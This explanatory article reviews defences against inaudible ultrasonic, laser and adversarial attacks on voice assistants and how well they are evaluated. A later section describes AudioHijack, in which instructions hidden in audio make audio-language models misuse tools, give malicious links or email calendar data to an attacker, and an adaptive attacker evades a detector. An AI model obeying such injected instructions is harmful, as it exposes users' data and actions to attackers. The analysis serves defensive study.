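LipRead needs only one microphone and new software, and Roy and colleagues designed it to work without separate training for each device. Later tests cast doubt on whether it does. In *EarArray* (2021), Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that the lopsided waveform appeared on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or an iPhone SE. For *MetaGuardian* (2025), Ning, Wang and Tang recorded one attack command 30 times on each of several devices. LipRead's three measurements differed between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%, and these differences led an iPhone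 14 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a Xiaomi 14 to accept the attack as genuine.

Both papers propose defences that compete with LipRead, so the researchers had a reason to look for its weaknesses. But the largest difference in the later test was in the lopsidedness, the measurement that the earlier team had already found unreliable. A manufacturer could probably adjust the boundary for each microphone it uses, but LipRead would then lose the simplicity that makes it attractive.

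Roy and colleagues also concede that they haven't proved that an attacker can't remove all three clues. They couldn't describe speech and real noise precisely enough mathematically to attempt a proof.

### Levels around the device

EarArray, developed by several of the DolphinAttack researchers, compares how loud a command is at microphones on different sides of a device. This evidence doesn't depend on how a particular microphone distorts sound.

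Sound bends easily around an object that is small compared with its wavelength. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 69 cm, so it passes around a speaker 10 cm wide and reaches all sides at similar levels. At 25,000 Hz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so the same speaker casts an acoustic shadow. In the researchers' simulation, the microphone facing the ultrasound received the most energy, those at the sides received less, and almost none reached the back.

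The paper also attributes the difference to air absorbing ultrasound faster than audible sound, but that effect is tiny across a single device and matters much less than the shadow. At 25,000 Hz, air absorbs roughly 1 dB per metre, or 0.1 dB over 10 cm.

The squaring inside the microphones further increases the difference in level between the near and far sides of the device. When the source is 60 cm from the device's centre, spreading alone makes any sound about 1.5 dB weaker on the far side. For a command recovered from ultrasound, the squaring raises this difference to about 3 dB, not counting the shadow.

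EarArray never has to record the ultrasound itself. It keeps the part of each microphone's signal between 50 and 2,000 Hz, discards pauses and divides the speech into windows of 0.4 seconds. It then measures the power at each microphone and calculates three features:

- the difference between the highest and lowest power
- the standard deviation of the powers across the microphones
- the correlation between the spectra of the two microphones whose powers differ most

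In a hypothetical example, five microphones receive a genuine voice at relative powers of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, with a range of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.06. An ultrasonic command might give 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, with a range of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The correlation probably also falls, because background noise makes up more of the recording at the shadowed microphone.

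A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, then classifies the features as audible speech or an attack. One feature alone might not be enough to tell them apart. In an early test with a single tone, the variance between microphones ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 for audible sound and from 0.57 to 1 for ultrasound once the source was more than 30 cm away, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

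Zhang and colleagues report about 99% accuracy overall, and little change between 0.3 and 3 m. At 3 m the silent command was already too weak to work, so the detector covered the whole range of the attack they used. They then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Obstacle between the attacker and the device | at least 97.7% |
| Device near two walls | 97.8% to 100% |
| Phone-shaped prototype with three microphones | above 96.8% |
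| Two ultrasonic sources at equal distances on opposite sides | 91.1% |

Two sources on opposite sides of the device are the most serious problem because each sends sound into the other's acoustic shadow. EarArray missed about one in seven attacks when tested with this arrangement. While developing LipRead, Roy and colleagues found that comparing levels between microphones worked well, but they dropped the idea partly because two opposed beams made the levels look normal. EarArray lost less accuracy than their experience suggests, perhaps because its microphones faced in several directions.

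That placement also limits how far the results apply to products. The speaker-shaped prototype had one microphone in the centre of its top and four around its side. The smart speakers the researchers surveyed had all their microphones on top, where the speaker's body casts much less of a shadow. Like ArrayID's developers, the researchers couldn't test their method on those speakers.

The audible speech test used recordings of volunteers and synthetic voices played through a small Bluetooth loudspeaker. EarArray learned to accept any audible voice, including a replay, so it is not a substitute for liveness detection.

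It can also estimate an attack's direction by finding the microphone with the strongest signal. The result is only one of four directions, such as north or west, but it might help an owner work out which window to check. Accuracy was 100% in three directions and 97.89% in the fourth, which is the figure the paper headlines for direction finding.

### A cover in front of the microphone

MetaGuardian is a small 3D-printed resin cover, with no electronics, that blocks ultrasound before a microphone can square the signal. It is made from an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape lets it block or strengthen chosen frequencies.

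The ultrasonic part consists of small cavities. Each absorbs sound near a resonant frequency

f₀ = v / (4(h + r))

where v is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 3.43 mm, the cavity resonates at 25,000 Hz. A single cavity normally covers a band only 1,000 to 2,000 Hz wide, and Ning and colleagues estimate that about 13 would be necessary to block everything from 16,000 to 40,000 Hz. By placing cavities 0.1 mm apart in a line, so that each affects its neighbours, they widened the bands enough to use only three.

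In simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound in that range got through. If that figure is for sound pressure, the squaring would reduce the recovered voice to about 2% of its normal strength. The researchers say measurements agreed with the simulation, but in the same passage they describe one linear arrangement with 0.1 mm gaps as effective only up to 28,000 Hz.

A second structure, a coiled channel, counters audible perturbations by amplifying sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. The researchers argue that attackers often put perturbations in this band and that it carries only about 10% of the information in speech. Over-amplifying the band should therefore distort the perturbation more than the words. An attacker could respond by using lower frequencies, as they could against the frequency filters in other defences.

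The cover was tested on five phones and four smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. The paper lists all nine as susceptible to the three ultrasonic attacks it used, so the weakness found in 2017 apparently persists in much newer hardware.

| Attack | Distance | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | Longest ranges reported in earlier studies | 100% |
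| Ultrasonic | 0.5 m | more than 93% |
| Audible perturbations | Ranges at which earlier studies reported high success | 100% |
| Audible perturbations | 0.1 m | more than 97% |

The long-range tests are easy to overrate. One of the ultrasonic attacks works only half the time at its maximum range even without a cover, according to earlier work cited in the paper, so some of the failures might have happened without the cover too. Each rate is also based on 30 attempts. Thirty failures in a row are still fairly likely if the true success rate is a few percent, and they don't rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

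The results at half a metre are more informative because the ultrasound was strong enough for a few commands to get through. A failure rate of 93% means about two successes in 30 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Recognition of genuine commands was 100%, both for synthetic speech and for the voices of ten men and ten women. That is encouraging, but the paper's examples are short, common requests such as "Play music", and the laboratory was quiet. The test doesn't show whether the device would still wake to a soft "Alexa" from across a noisy kitchen, conditions in which a change in the spectrum would be most likely to cause misses.

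Size is a bigger drawback. The three cavities take up only 0.8 cubic centimetres, but the complete cover for a phone measures 40 × 25 × 15 mm, thicker than most phones. The version for smart speakers measures 25 × 20 × 10 mm and covers one microphone, so the original Echo, which has seven, would need several covers side by side. Ning and colleagues admit that such designs are often bulky, heavy and unattractive. A manufacturer might fit the cavities inside the case, but that would not protect devices people already own.

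The cover's frequencies are also fixed, so the researchers expect it to fail against attacks that change frequency. It can also block ultrasound that some devices use to detect gestures or nearby people, and that some liveness checks depend on.

### Longer range from smaller equipment

Ning and colleagues play down attackers' successes at close range because an attacker would need conspicuous equipment such as loudspeaker arrays and external power supplies. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) weakens that argument. It describes an attack device, built using metamaterials, that fits in a carry bag. The two studies came from the same university, and Ning and Tang worked on both.

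| Attack equipment | Longest reported range | Portable |
|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack, portable version | 0.27 m | Yes |
| LipRead's 61-loudspeaker array | 7.62 m | No |
| DolphinAttack, later long-range version | 19.8 m | No |
| Metamaterial device | 8.85 m | Yes |

The metamaterial device succeeded in 76% of attempts on average across five voice assistants at 8.85 m. The equipment with the longest range in the table achieved it against an iPhone X but reached only 10 m against an iPhone SE, so the figures aren't a strict ranking.

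With this change, defenders can no longer rely much on distance or bulky equipment to reveal an attack. Someone across a large room could attack with equipment carried in a bag. EarArray's tests stopped at 3 m because its designers didn't need to go further in 2021. MetaGuardian's attack tests didn't include the new device, though a passive cover should work at any distance if it weakens the arriving ultrasound enough.

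Walls still offer some protection, since the attacks by Roy and colleagues worked through open windows but failed when doors and windows were closed. They suspected that a more powerful source might get through but did not resolve the question.

An attacker who uses two sources to confuse EarArray may also have trouble keeping the attack inaudible. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* notes that uncoordinated ultrasonic sources can produce audible by-products when they play at the same time. Coordinating the sources might avoid this, but it makes the attack harder to set up.

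### When only one microphone responds

Light Commands, the 2020 laser attack by Sugawara and colleagues, is harder to detect acoustically because no sound travels to the device. The attacker points a laser beam of varying brightness at the microphone's opening, and the microphone responds as if to a voice. According to Ning and colleagues, the attack works from more than 100 m away. It needs a clear line of sight, for example through a window.

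LipRead would have little to detect in a command sent by laser. The m² trace appears because the microphone squares a modulated ultrasonic tone, but a laser doesn't need that squaring because its intensity can follow the voice waveform m directly. If the microphone responds roughly in proportion to the light, the recording contains m without the trace.

Comparing the microphones' signals should still reveal an attack when the light beam hits only one of them. A voice from 1 m away is almost equally loud at every microphone in a ring 10 cm across. Even if someone speaks 2 cm from one microphone, the opposite one is about 12 cm away, and the voice is only about 16 dB quieter there. An ordinary voice therefore doesn't produce a clear "Alexa" at one working microphone and only background noise at all the others.

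EarArray measures this kind of difference, and Zhang and colleagues write that it could therefore detect Light Commands, but they didn't test this. The classifier learned from ultrasound, and a recording with speech at only one microphone would be very different from its training examples. It might be safer to use a simple rule that accepts a keyword only if at least two microphones recorded it at plausible levels. A device with many microphones could apply that rule even when dust or a cloth blocks one of them.

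Smart speakers often combine the signals from their microphones into one to pick out a voice. The device would have to compare the signals before this step, because afterwards the speech from one microphone and the silence from the others are no longer separate. Only the manufacturer can add this check to a closed product.

Light that reached several microphones would make their levels look more natural, as two opposed sources do with ultrasound, but timing could still help detect the attack. Sound takes about 0.29 milliseconds to cross 10 cm, almost five samples at 16,000 samples per second, while light from a single source reaches every microphone at practically the same moment. A voice from directly above a flat ring of microphones also reaches them all at once, so equal timing wouldn't prove an attack. The device could also look for small differences between microphones caused by echoes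 from the walls, which light wouldn't produce. None of these studies tested either idea.

A home with several devices can use a similar check by basing the decision on more than one of them, because a phone on the table won't pick up a beam aimed at the assistant on the windowsill.

A device with one microphone can't compare signals between microphones, so it needs a physical barrier. MetaGuardian's cover is made of opaque resin. When the researchers pointed a 60-milliwatt laser at both versions of the cover from five angles, a light sensor detected no light getting through. They didn't try to send a command to a covered device, but a microphone can't turn light into a signal if no light reaches it. A thinner option is a film in front of the microphone's membrane to block straight beams, which Light Commands proposes, according to Zhang and colleagues.

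## Attackers who know the defence or avoid the air

An opaque cover stops a laser even if the attacker knows the cover is there, but few other checks are that simple. An attacker who has studied a filter or a liveness test may find a sound that passes it, or may send the command without using a microphone. The value of a test result therefore depends on which attackers the test included and on what the designers claim.

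### What a defence can claim

The easiest claim to support is that a defence stops known attacks, because researchers can play existing attack sounds and count how many fail. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the attacker in such a test a static adversary, someone who doesn't know that a defence exists. ArrayID detected all 100 hidden voice commands in a test of this kind. That result is useful evidence about people who reuse published attacks, but weak evidence about other attackers.

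A designer can also claim that the defence makes attacks harder for an adaptive attacker. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should start work only after the designers have completely specified the defence, and should get another turn if they change it. Researchers also have to measure how much harder the attack becomes, for example by comparing the loudness, equipment or number of attempts it needs with and without the defence.

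The same paper recommends measuring a defence against the most effective attack on each input, instead of reporting only the one attack that does best overall. Suppose one attack works on four of ten sounds, a second on three others and a third on two more. The best single attack succeeds on only 40% of the sounds, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90%.

Only a mathematical proof can show that no attack within a stated limit will succeed, because failed attacks can't rule out one that nobody has tried. Even with a proof, the attacker may be able to exceed the limit. If a proof covers every perturbation below 1% of full scale at the microphone, an attacker can play a louder one and hope that people mistake it for traffic. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as a case in which attackers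 broke defences that had such proofs. No acoustic defence described so far has one, and EKOS's argument about satisfying several models at once is not a proof.

### Why physics should help

Most of these defences rest on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. The attacker has to send the signal through the air to the assistant's microphone.
2. The air and the equipment limit which signals can arrive.
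3. The check measures something that this limit affects.
4. The attacker can't imitate what the check measures.

If all four are true, an attack either fails on the way to the microphone or can be detected when it arrives. If one is false, the check may still stop careless attackers, but there is no longer a physical reason to expect it to stop careful ones.

The strongest objection to relying on the air to limit attacks is that the limit changes as attacks improve. Only four of 60 *Imperio* files worked in ordinary rooms with a clear path, but a better simulation could raise that number, and a plain recording of "Alexa" is barely affected by the air. Some limits, however, don't depend on the attacker's skill. A loudspeaker half a metre from one phone and four metres from another is about 18 dB louder at the first in open air, whatever it plays. A check based on that difference should stay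 useful longer than one that relies on current attacks being fragile.

A check may also measure something other than the physical limit. A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which could be a double echo, a particular room or the habits of 20 volunteers. Designers can address this by deriving the measurement from the physics, as LipRead did with the trace below 50 Hz, and by varying people, rooms and equipment until only the physical cause stays constant.

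### What an attacker can imitate

An attacker who knows about a check can include it in the search for a perturbation. If c(x) is the check's suspicion score for a sound x, the attacker looks for a sound that minimises

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · c(x)

The first term is the usual loss, and the weight λ sets how much avoiding suspicion matters. This works well if the attacker can change c(x) by editing the audio file, but some physical measurements don't respond to such edits.

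Suppose a loudspeaker plays a signal with the spectrum X(f). Microphone k records Hₖ(f) · X(f), where Hₖ describes the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. Dividing one microphone's recording R₁ by another's, R₂, gives

R₁(f) / R₂(f) = H₁(f) / H₂(f)

The attacker's signal cancels out of this ratio, so no edit to the file can change it as long as noise is low and the loudspeaker doesn't distort. That doesn't guarantee detection, because the attacker can put the loudspeaker where a person might stand. The check then works only if a mouth there would produce a different ratio.

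A second loudspeaker playing its own signal Z(f) gives the attacker more control. With G₁ and G₂ for its paths to the two microphones, the recordings become

R₁ = H₁X + G₁Z

R₂ = H₂X + G₂Z

An attacker who knew all four acoustic responses, from each of two loudspeakers to each of two microphones, could make the microphones record almost any pair of signals, because two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution. A stereo television already has two loudspeakers. In practice, the responses are hard to know because they change whenever someone moves a chair. More microphones also help the defender. With six microphones and two loudspeakers, the attacker has to satisfy six equations with two signals, and an exact solution generally doesn't exist. An approximate solution might still pass a check that tolerates normal variation.

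The attacker can also change the source of the sound. Mystique's plastic tube produced a live voice that the speaker-identification model mistook for someone else's. Defenders can answer that such attacks are harder to repeat in thousands of homes than one carried by a song on the radio, because the tube or set of synchronised loudspeakers has to be in the room.

### Combined defences under attack

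The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from image recognition. He et al. tested whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the models and defences.

One defence, feature squeezing, compares a model's outputs for an image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy in detecting attacks by a static adversary, meaning one unaware of the defence. Warren He and colleagues fooled it on every image they attacked. They had the same success against a group of networks that specialised in commonly confused digits, and against a combination of three unrelated detectors that rejected an image if any one of them flagged it.

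In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 by fitting existing techniques more carefully to each one.

One of the 13 defences protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording and checking whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. An ordinary perturbation may depend on the whole recording and stop working when the check removes some of it. Tramèr and colleagues optimised their perturbation for the full recording and three shorter portions together, and it fooled both the recogniser and the check every time.

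The table shows how much larger the perturbations had to be than on an unprotected model. The decibel column converts each ratio using the formula for sound pressure.

| Defence | Increase in the perturbation | In decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Partial transcripts, speech | 12% | 1 dB |
| Three detectors, photographs | about 60% | 4 dB |
| Specialised networks, digits | 81% | 5 dB |
| Feature squeezing, photographs | 181% | 9 dB |
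| Feature squeezing, digits | 245% | 11 dB |

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one, partly because attacks transfer between them. Perturbations made for one detector fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases. *ATHENA* (2020) finds that two or three image transformations rarely cover every kind of attack, but suggests that many diverse ones can complement each other. A large number isn't enough by itself, since He and colleagues defeated a group of 21 specialised networks.

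How far this carries over to a living room depends on how much the perturbation can grow before people notice it. In a photograph, a perturbation three times as large can still be invisible, but sound in a room leaves less margin. Yakura and Sakuma's hidden "hello world" was only 9.3 dB weaker than the Bach clip that carried it, so an extra 11 dB would have made it louder than the music. An increase that He and colleagues could dismiss for images might therefore expose an attack over the air. The speech result, at 1 dB, is less encouraging, but it concerns a check on the transcript, which an attacker can satisfy by editing the file. Tramèr and colleagues supplied that file directly to the recogniser, so the result doesn't show how well a check on several microphones would work.

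Tramèr and colleagues' method applies to audio better than their percentages do. In one of the 13 cases, the designers had reported that a group of image models kept 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same limit on the perturbation and improved only the search. Larger steps cut accuracy to 26%, more steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts and a different type of attack cut it to zero. Surviving a hurried attack is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works.

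Another of the defences, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks. The attack needed to win only two votes, but it averaged all three networks' outputs instead and still cut accuracy to 1.5%. The tests of EKOS added up the models' scores in much the same way. This crude method can evidently be strong enough against some voting defences, but EMPIR's networks all received the whole image, whereas EKOS's models receive different frequencies.

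### Random filters

Some designers choose a filter at random for each input, so the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this approach is flawed. Ilia Shumailov also worked on EKOS, which chooses its filters and models at random.

The paper reports that most such defences are not random enough to withstand even standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. The defences it examined include random cropping and rescaling of images. A perturbation that works for one crop may work for most others, so an attacker doesn't always need to guess the exact crop.

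Gao and colleagues also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A useful model has to recognise a cat, or the word "Alexa", whatever random change the defence makes. Training the model to ignore those changes keeps it accurate for genuine users, but the better it learns to ignore them, the less they disrupt attack inputs.

EKOS has an option to shift the edges of its filters, which lowers accuracy. If the trade-off found with images holds for sound, training the models on the shifted filters to recover that accuracy would also remove some of the protection. Nobody has tested this on keyword spotters, and the experiments on images can't show how large the effect would be.

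The result is less damaging to EKOS's fixed slices. In slides for a talk on the paper, Gao suggests forcing an attacker to solve separate problems whose solutions don't transfer, for instance by giving models independent parts of the input. Slicing the spectrum is a version of that idea, though EKOS's slices overlap. Gao also says that randomness still makes black-box attacks, those by an outsider who can't see inside the model, harder.

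*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) goes further and recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. Randomness favours attackers who can try repeatedly, as EKOS's random draws do. It also makes a defence hard to evaluate, because a failed attack may only have been unlucky.

### A hijacking that needs no loudspeaker

All of these attackers still face the check, but AudioHijack, an attack published in April 2026, avoids the microphone altogether. It targets large audio-language models, which process sound directly and answer in text or speech. Some of these models can also use tools, for example to search the web or send an email.

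In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in a recording and wants the model to follow it when a user later submits the recording, perhaps to get a transcript of a meeting or the name of a song. The attacker knows the model's parameters but not what the user will ask.

The attack convolves short pieces of the recording s with filters that start out as a recorded room impulse response, rather than adding a signal δ to s. The result sounds like a recording made in an echoing room. But these filters can change several times a second, while a real room's response stays nearly the same when nothing moves. A detector might be able to look for such changes, though the researchers didn't test one.

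The paper reports average success rates of 79% to 96% for hijacking 13 models. Both ends of that range come from tests of tool misuse on three of the models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing a request or giving out a malicious link, the averages across all 13 models were 84% to 94%. The attacks succeeded much less often against SpeechGPT, at rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 sound units, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to steer it.

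All the reported tests were digital. The researchers ran open models on their own computers and sent files to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral through APIs. Success rates on the commercial models ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the model and the goal, but the researchers had selected recordings that already worked on a local model. They list phones and smart speakers as future work.

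The resemblance to reverberation therefore helps hide the attack from listeners, but it doesn't show that the attack would work in a real room. If a loudspeaker played the altered recording, the microphone would receive s ∗ k ∗ h instead of s ∗ k, where s is the original recording, k is the attacker's filter and h is the room's impulse response. The room's added filtering might destroy the hidden instruction.

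The researchers tried five defences, none of which measured anything about a sound source or a room.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning the model, with examples | Success fell by less than 7 points for most goals |
| Asking the model to review its answer | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Hiding part of the sound and comparing outputs | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% |
| Distorting the sound, as in *WaveGuard* | Little better than chance |
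| Inspecting how much attention the model pays to the recording | Caught 93% of attacks |

Only the last defence faced an adaptive attacker, who reduced how strongly the attack drew the model's attention. Detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 points. This was a mild test by the standards of Tramèr and colleagues because the attacker changed only one part of the method, so 69% may overestimate detection against a stronger attacker.

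Asking the user for confirmation is a more practical form of resistance, and it works no matter how the command arrived. It appeared by accident when the hidden instruction told the models to look up calendar entries and email them to the attacker. One model did so in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending.

### Where a wake word would have mattered

AudioHijack was tested without a wake-word step, so requiring a wake word would have made a difference only if the attacker had needed to wake the assistant. An attacker who played the same recording to an idle Echo would first have to get past the keyword spotter and any check around it, because the perturbation targets a large model, not the small one that detects "Alexa". A user can also get the attacker past these checks by accident. Someone who asks "Alexa, what song is this?" while the attacker's music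 is playing passes the wake-word check and a liveness test, and the assistant then listens to the music.

Large audio-language models could also make wake words less secure if they took over detecting them. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made noises of two to four seconds that caused the model Qwen2-Audio to output "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a command. In digital tests, every noise worked in all ten runs, even at a peak level of 1% of full scale. They also report that such attacks work over the air when they design the noise to withstand time shifts, background noise and missing frequencies. But they describe this as a basic scenario without real wake-word detection, so the results for this general model don't show that the noises would trigger a dedicated keyword spotter.

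A recording that reaches an assistant as a file bypasses acoustic checks. Chen and colleagues point out that an online speech recogniser may have neither a transmission channel nor a sensor stage. A liveness test on the file wouldn't help much, because legitimate recordings, such as podcasts and recorded meetings, also lack the cues of a person standing beside the device.

Calls present a similar problem, because an AI assistant taking notes in an online meeting receives each participant's voice as data. The voice may have crossed the air in the participant's room, but an attacker controls their own room and can send an audio file instead of microphone input. The other participants' microphones record nothing useful about the source. If another participant plays the call through a loudspeaker near an Echo, the sound crosses the air there and the Echo's own checks apply again.

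A command played during an open session still travels through the air, but a check that runs only on the wake word isn't applied to it. To catch such commands, the designer would have to run a liveness test on every request.

A check at the microphone is still useful if most attackers in a home have to use sound, even though it doesn't stop attacks that arrive another way. Its designers should claim only that it protects the microphone. A product that also accepts files and calls needs controls on what the assistant may do with them, such as asking the user to confirm before it sends an email.

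### A test for a physical defence

The following procedure would test whether an acoustic check makes attacks harder for an adaptive attacker. It assumes the check decides whether to accept a wake-up, but most of it also applies to filters and votes.

The designers specify the attacks they claim to stop, including which equipment the attacker may use, how loud and how close it may be, and how many attempts count. Claiming to stop attacks from one loudspeaker is different from claiming to stop attacks from a stereo pair. The designers also set the check's threshold before the test, so they can't adjust it after seeing the attacks.

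The designers train the check in one set of rooms and test it in others, with people, loudspeakers and microphones that weren't used in training. They first change one of these at a time to find the cause of any errors, then change them all together. People also say the wake word in the test rooms so that the designers can measure false rejections at the same threshold.

The attacker should optimise against the keyword model, the check and a simulation of the whole path from loudspeaker to microphone. The search should continue until more effort stops improving the result, and it should include at least one very different method. If this attacker does no better than one who ignores the check, the attack is probably faulty. Tramèr and colleagues treated that pattern as a warning sign in one of their 13 cases. The attacker should also choose the final sounds in practice rooms and play them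 in the test rooms, so that lucky recordings don't inflate the measured success rate.

To separate the check's effect from the room's, the researchers record every sound they play and run the keyword model on the recording with and without the check. Suppose 100 attack sounds wake the unprotected device eight times and the protected one twice. The check stopped six of those eight attacks, and the room or the keyword model stopped the other 92. Reporting 98% protection would credit the check with all 98. Eight attacks is also a small sample. Stopping six of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%, so the test needs attacks that often wake an unprotected device.

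**Tests should include controls whose expected results are known.** A plain recording of the wake word should wake the unprotected device from the attacker's position. If it doesn't, the position is out of range, and failed attacks from there are not evidence that the defence works. Playing the original music without the perturbation shows how often the device wakes by accident. The attacker should also run a digital test with no limit on the perturbation. Enough distortion should always work eventually, so Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the speech defence's original evaluation because even an unlimited attack sometimes failed. For a sound that blocks the wake word, the control is ordinary music at the same level.

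Tests need enough repeated plays to catch attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Repetition is especially important for defences that use randomness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that researchers typically judge these defences on 10 to 30 random draws, and argues that the number must be large enough to estimate the defence's average response accurately. Results for a voice assistant should give the attack's success rate for one attempt and for ten, because an attacker may get more than one try. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty plays in each of ten rooms are therefore more informative than 300 plays in one.

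## What the checks cost the people who use the assistant

A check on every wake-up will mostly examine the owner's own speech. Someone who says "Alexa" 20 times a day says it 7,300 times a year. If a check refuses 3% of genuine wake words, it will refuse that person 219 times a year, or about four times a week.

Adding a second check with the same error rate raises the share refused to 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, if the two checks make mistakes independently. This amounts to 431 refusals a year, and five such checks would produce more than 1,000. The mistakes probably overlap, though, because a soft voice or a loud dishwasher can make an utterance fail several checks at once. The combined rate for two checks is between 3% and 6%.

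An average can also hide one person's bad experience. Suppose a check refuses 19 people 1% of the time and a twentieth person 41% of the time. The average is still 3%, but the twentieth person is refused eight times a day. The others can repeat the word, but this person will often be refused again. The ArrayID liveness detector's errors were also uneven, though less so. Its average false-rejection rate was 0.39%, but Meng and colleagues found no errors for six of the 20 participants and false-rejection rates above 1% for two.

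### When nearly every alarm is false

Let p be the share of wake-ups that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the check catches, and r the share of genuine wake-ups it refuses. The share of alarms that are correct is then

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · r)

If one wake-up in 10,000 is an attack and the check catches 95% of attacks, 10,000 wake-ups produce about one correct alarm and 300 false ones, so only 0.3% of the alarms are correct. The owner in our example would take 500 days to reach 10,000 wake-ups.

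| Share of wake-ups that are attacks | Correct alarms if the check refuses 3% of genuine speech | Correct alarms if it refuses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 91% |

The rate of one attack in 10,000 wake-ups is an assumption, and it is probably too high. In a million homes with 20 wake-ups a day each, it would mean 2,000 attacks a day. If attacks are rarer, an even smaller share of the alarms is correct.

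Catching more attacks would hardly make the alarms more reliable, because even a check that caught every attack would be right in only 0.3% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at one attack in 10,000, the check could refuse only about one genuine wake word in 10,500. No detector tested so far has shown a false alarm rate that low.

### How often assistants wake by mistake

A check is easier to justify if it also stops accidental activations, which are much more common than attacks. The standard measurement of these activations is from *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020). The researchers played 134 hours of television to smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Harman Kardon. They filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations, and used the subtitles to exclude scenes in which somebody said the wake word.

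Their best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is for a Google Home Mini during one series, *The West Wing*. The test included 11 hours of that series, so the figure represents only about ten activations. Across all 12 series, the Harman Kardon speaker and a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rates, at 0.40 an hour each. Apple's HomePod followed at 0.38.

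Even 0.40 activations an hour may be too high an estimate for ordinary viewing. Dubois and colleagues played everything twice and counted an activation once if it occurred at the same moment in both rounds. The Harman Kardon speaker had 54 such distinct activations, which gives 0.40 an hour over 134 hours of material, but the speaker had listened for 268 hours. The true rate was between 0.20 an hour, if each activation occurred in only one round, and 0.40, if every one occurred in both. When the researchers replayed the triggering scenes, most woke the speaker less than a quarter of the time, which suggests that the true rate was nearer 0.20.

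At those rates, a household that watches four hours of television a day would have roughly 290 to 580 false activations a year. The owner in the earlier example would be refused 219 times, so the two problems are similar in size.

The harm depends partly on how long each activation lasts. In the television tests, 10% of activations lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod and 8 seconds on the Echo Dot that responded to "Echo". The longest lasted 43 seconds, but the researchers treated such cases as outliers because each occurred in only one experiment.

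Ahmed and colleagues recorded longer activations in their tests with five Echos, with a median of 6.3 seconds and a maximum of 86. At the pace of dialogue in *The West Wing*, 6.3 seconds is about 15 words and 86 seconds is more than 200. They deliberately made the conditions difficult, choosing sounds likely to wake the devices and playing them in a large room with uncontrolled background noise, whereas Dubois and colleagues put the speakers in a small insulated cabinet. Both groups timed the device's light, which may not match the length of the recording exactly.

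At the Echo tests' average of 5.75 seconds each, 290 to 580 activations a year would add up to about half an hour to an hour of recorded sound. This estimate is rough because it combines a rate from one experiment with a duration from another. Television may also be a poor substitute for a family's conversation. The television tests date from 2019 and early 2020, before Alexa+ and the latest Echo hardware, so current speakers may behave quite differently.

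A liveness detector could stop many of these activations, because the sound comes from a loudspeaker. If a television wakes the assistant 1.6 times a day, and the detector catches 95% of those activations and refuses 3% of the owner's 20 daily wake words, it raises about 1.5 correct alarms and 0.6 false ones a day. That makes 72% of its alarms correct, compared with 0.3% when only attacks count. If the television wakes the assistant half as often, 56% are correct. A detector that looks only for adversarial perturbations wouldn't stop these activations, because an actor saying "Alex" is ordinary speech with no such perturbation.

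### Refuse, ask or wait for a risky command

A designer still has to decide what the assistant does after an alarm. The simplest response is to refuse silently, but the owner can't tell that apart from the device not hearing the word, and gets no warning if the attack was real. A spoken message about a possible attack would be worse, because only one alarm in 317 is correct and people would soon ignore the message.

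With 316 false alarms for each correct one, refusing flagged commands helps overall only if an attack would do more than 316 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. If a mistaken refusal wastes five seconds of the owner's time, the attack would have to do as much harm as wasting at least 26 minutes. An attack that plays an unwanted song does less harm than that, but one that opens the garage while the family is away could easily do more.

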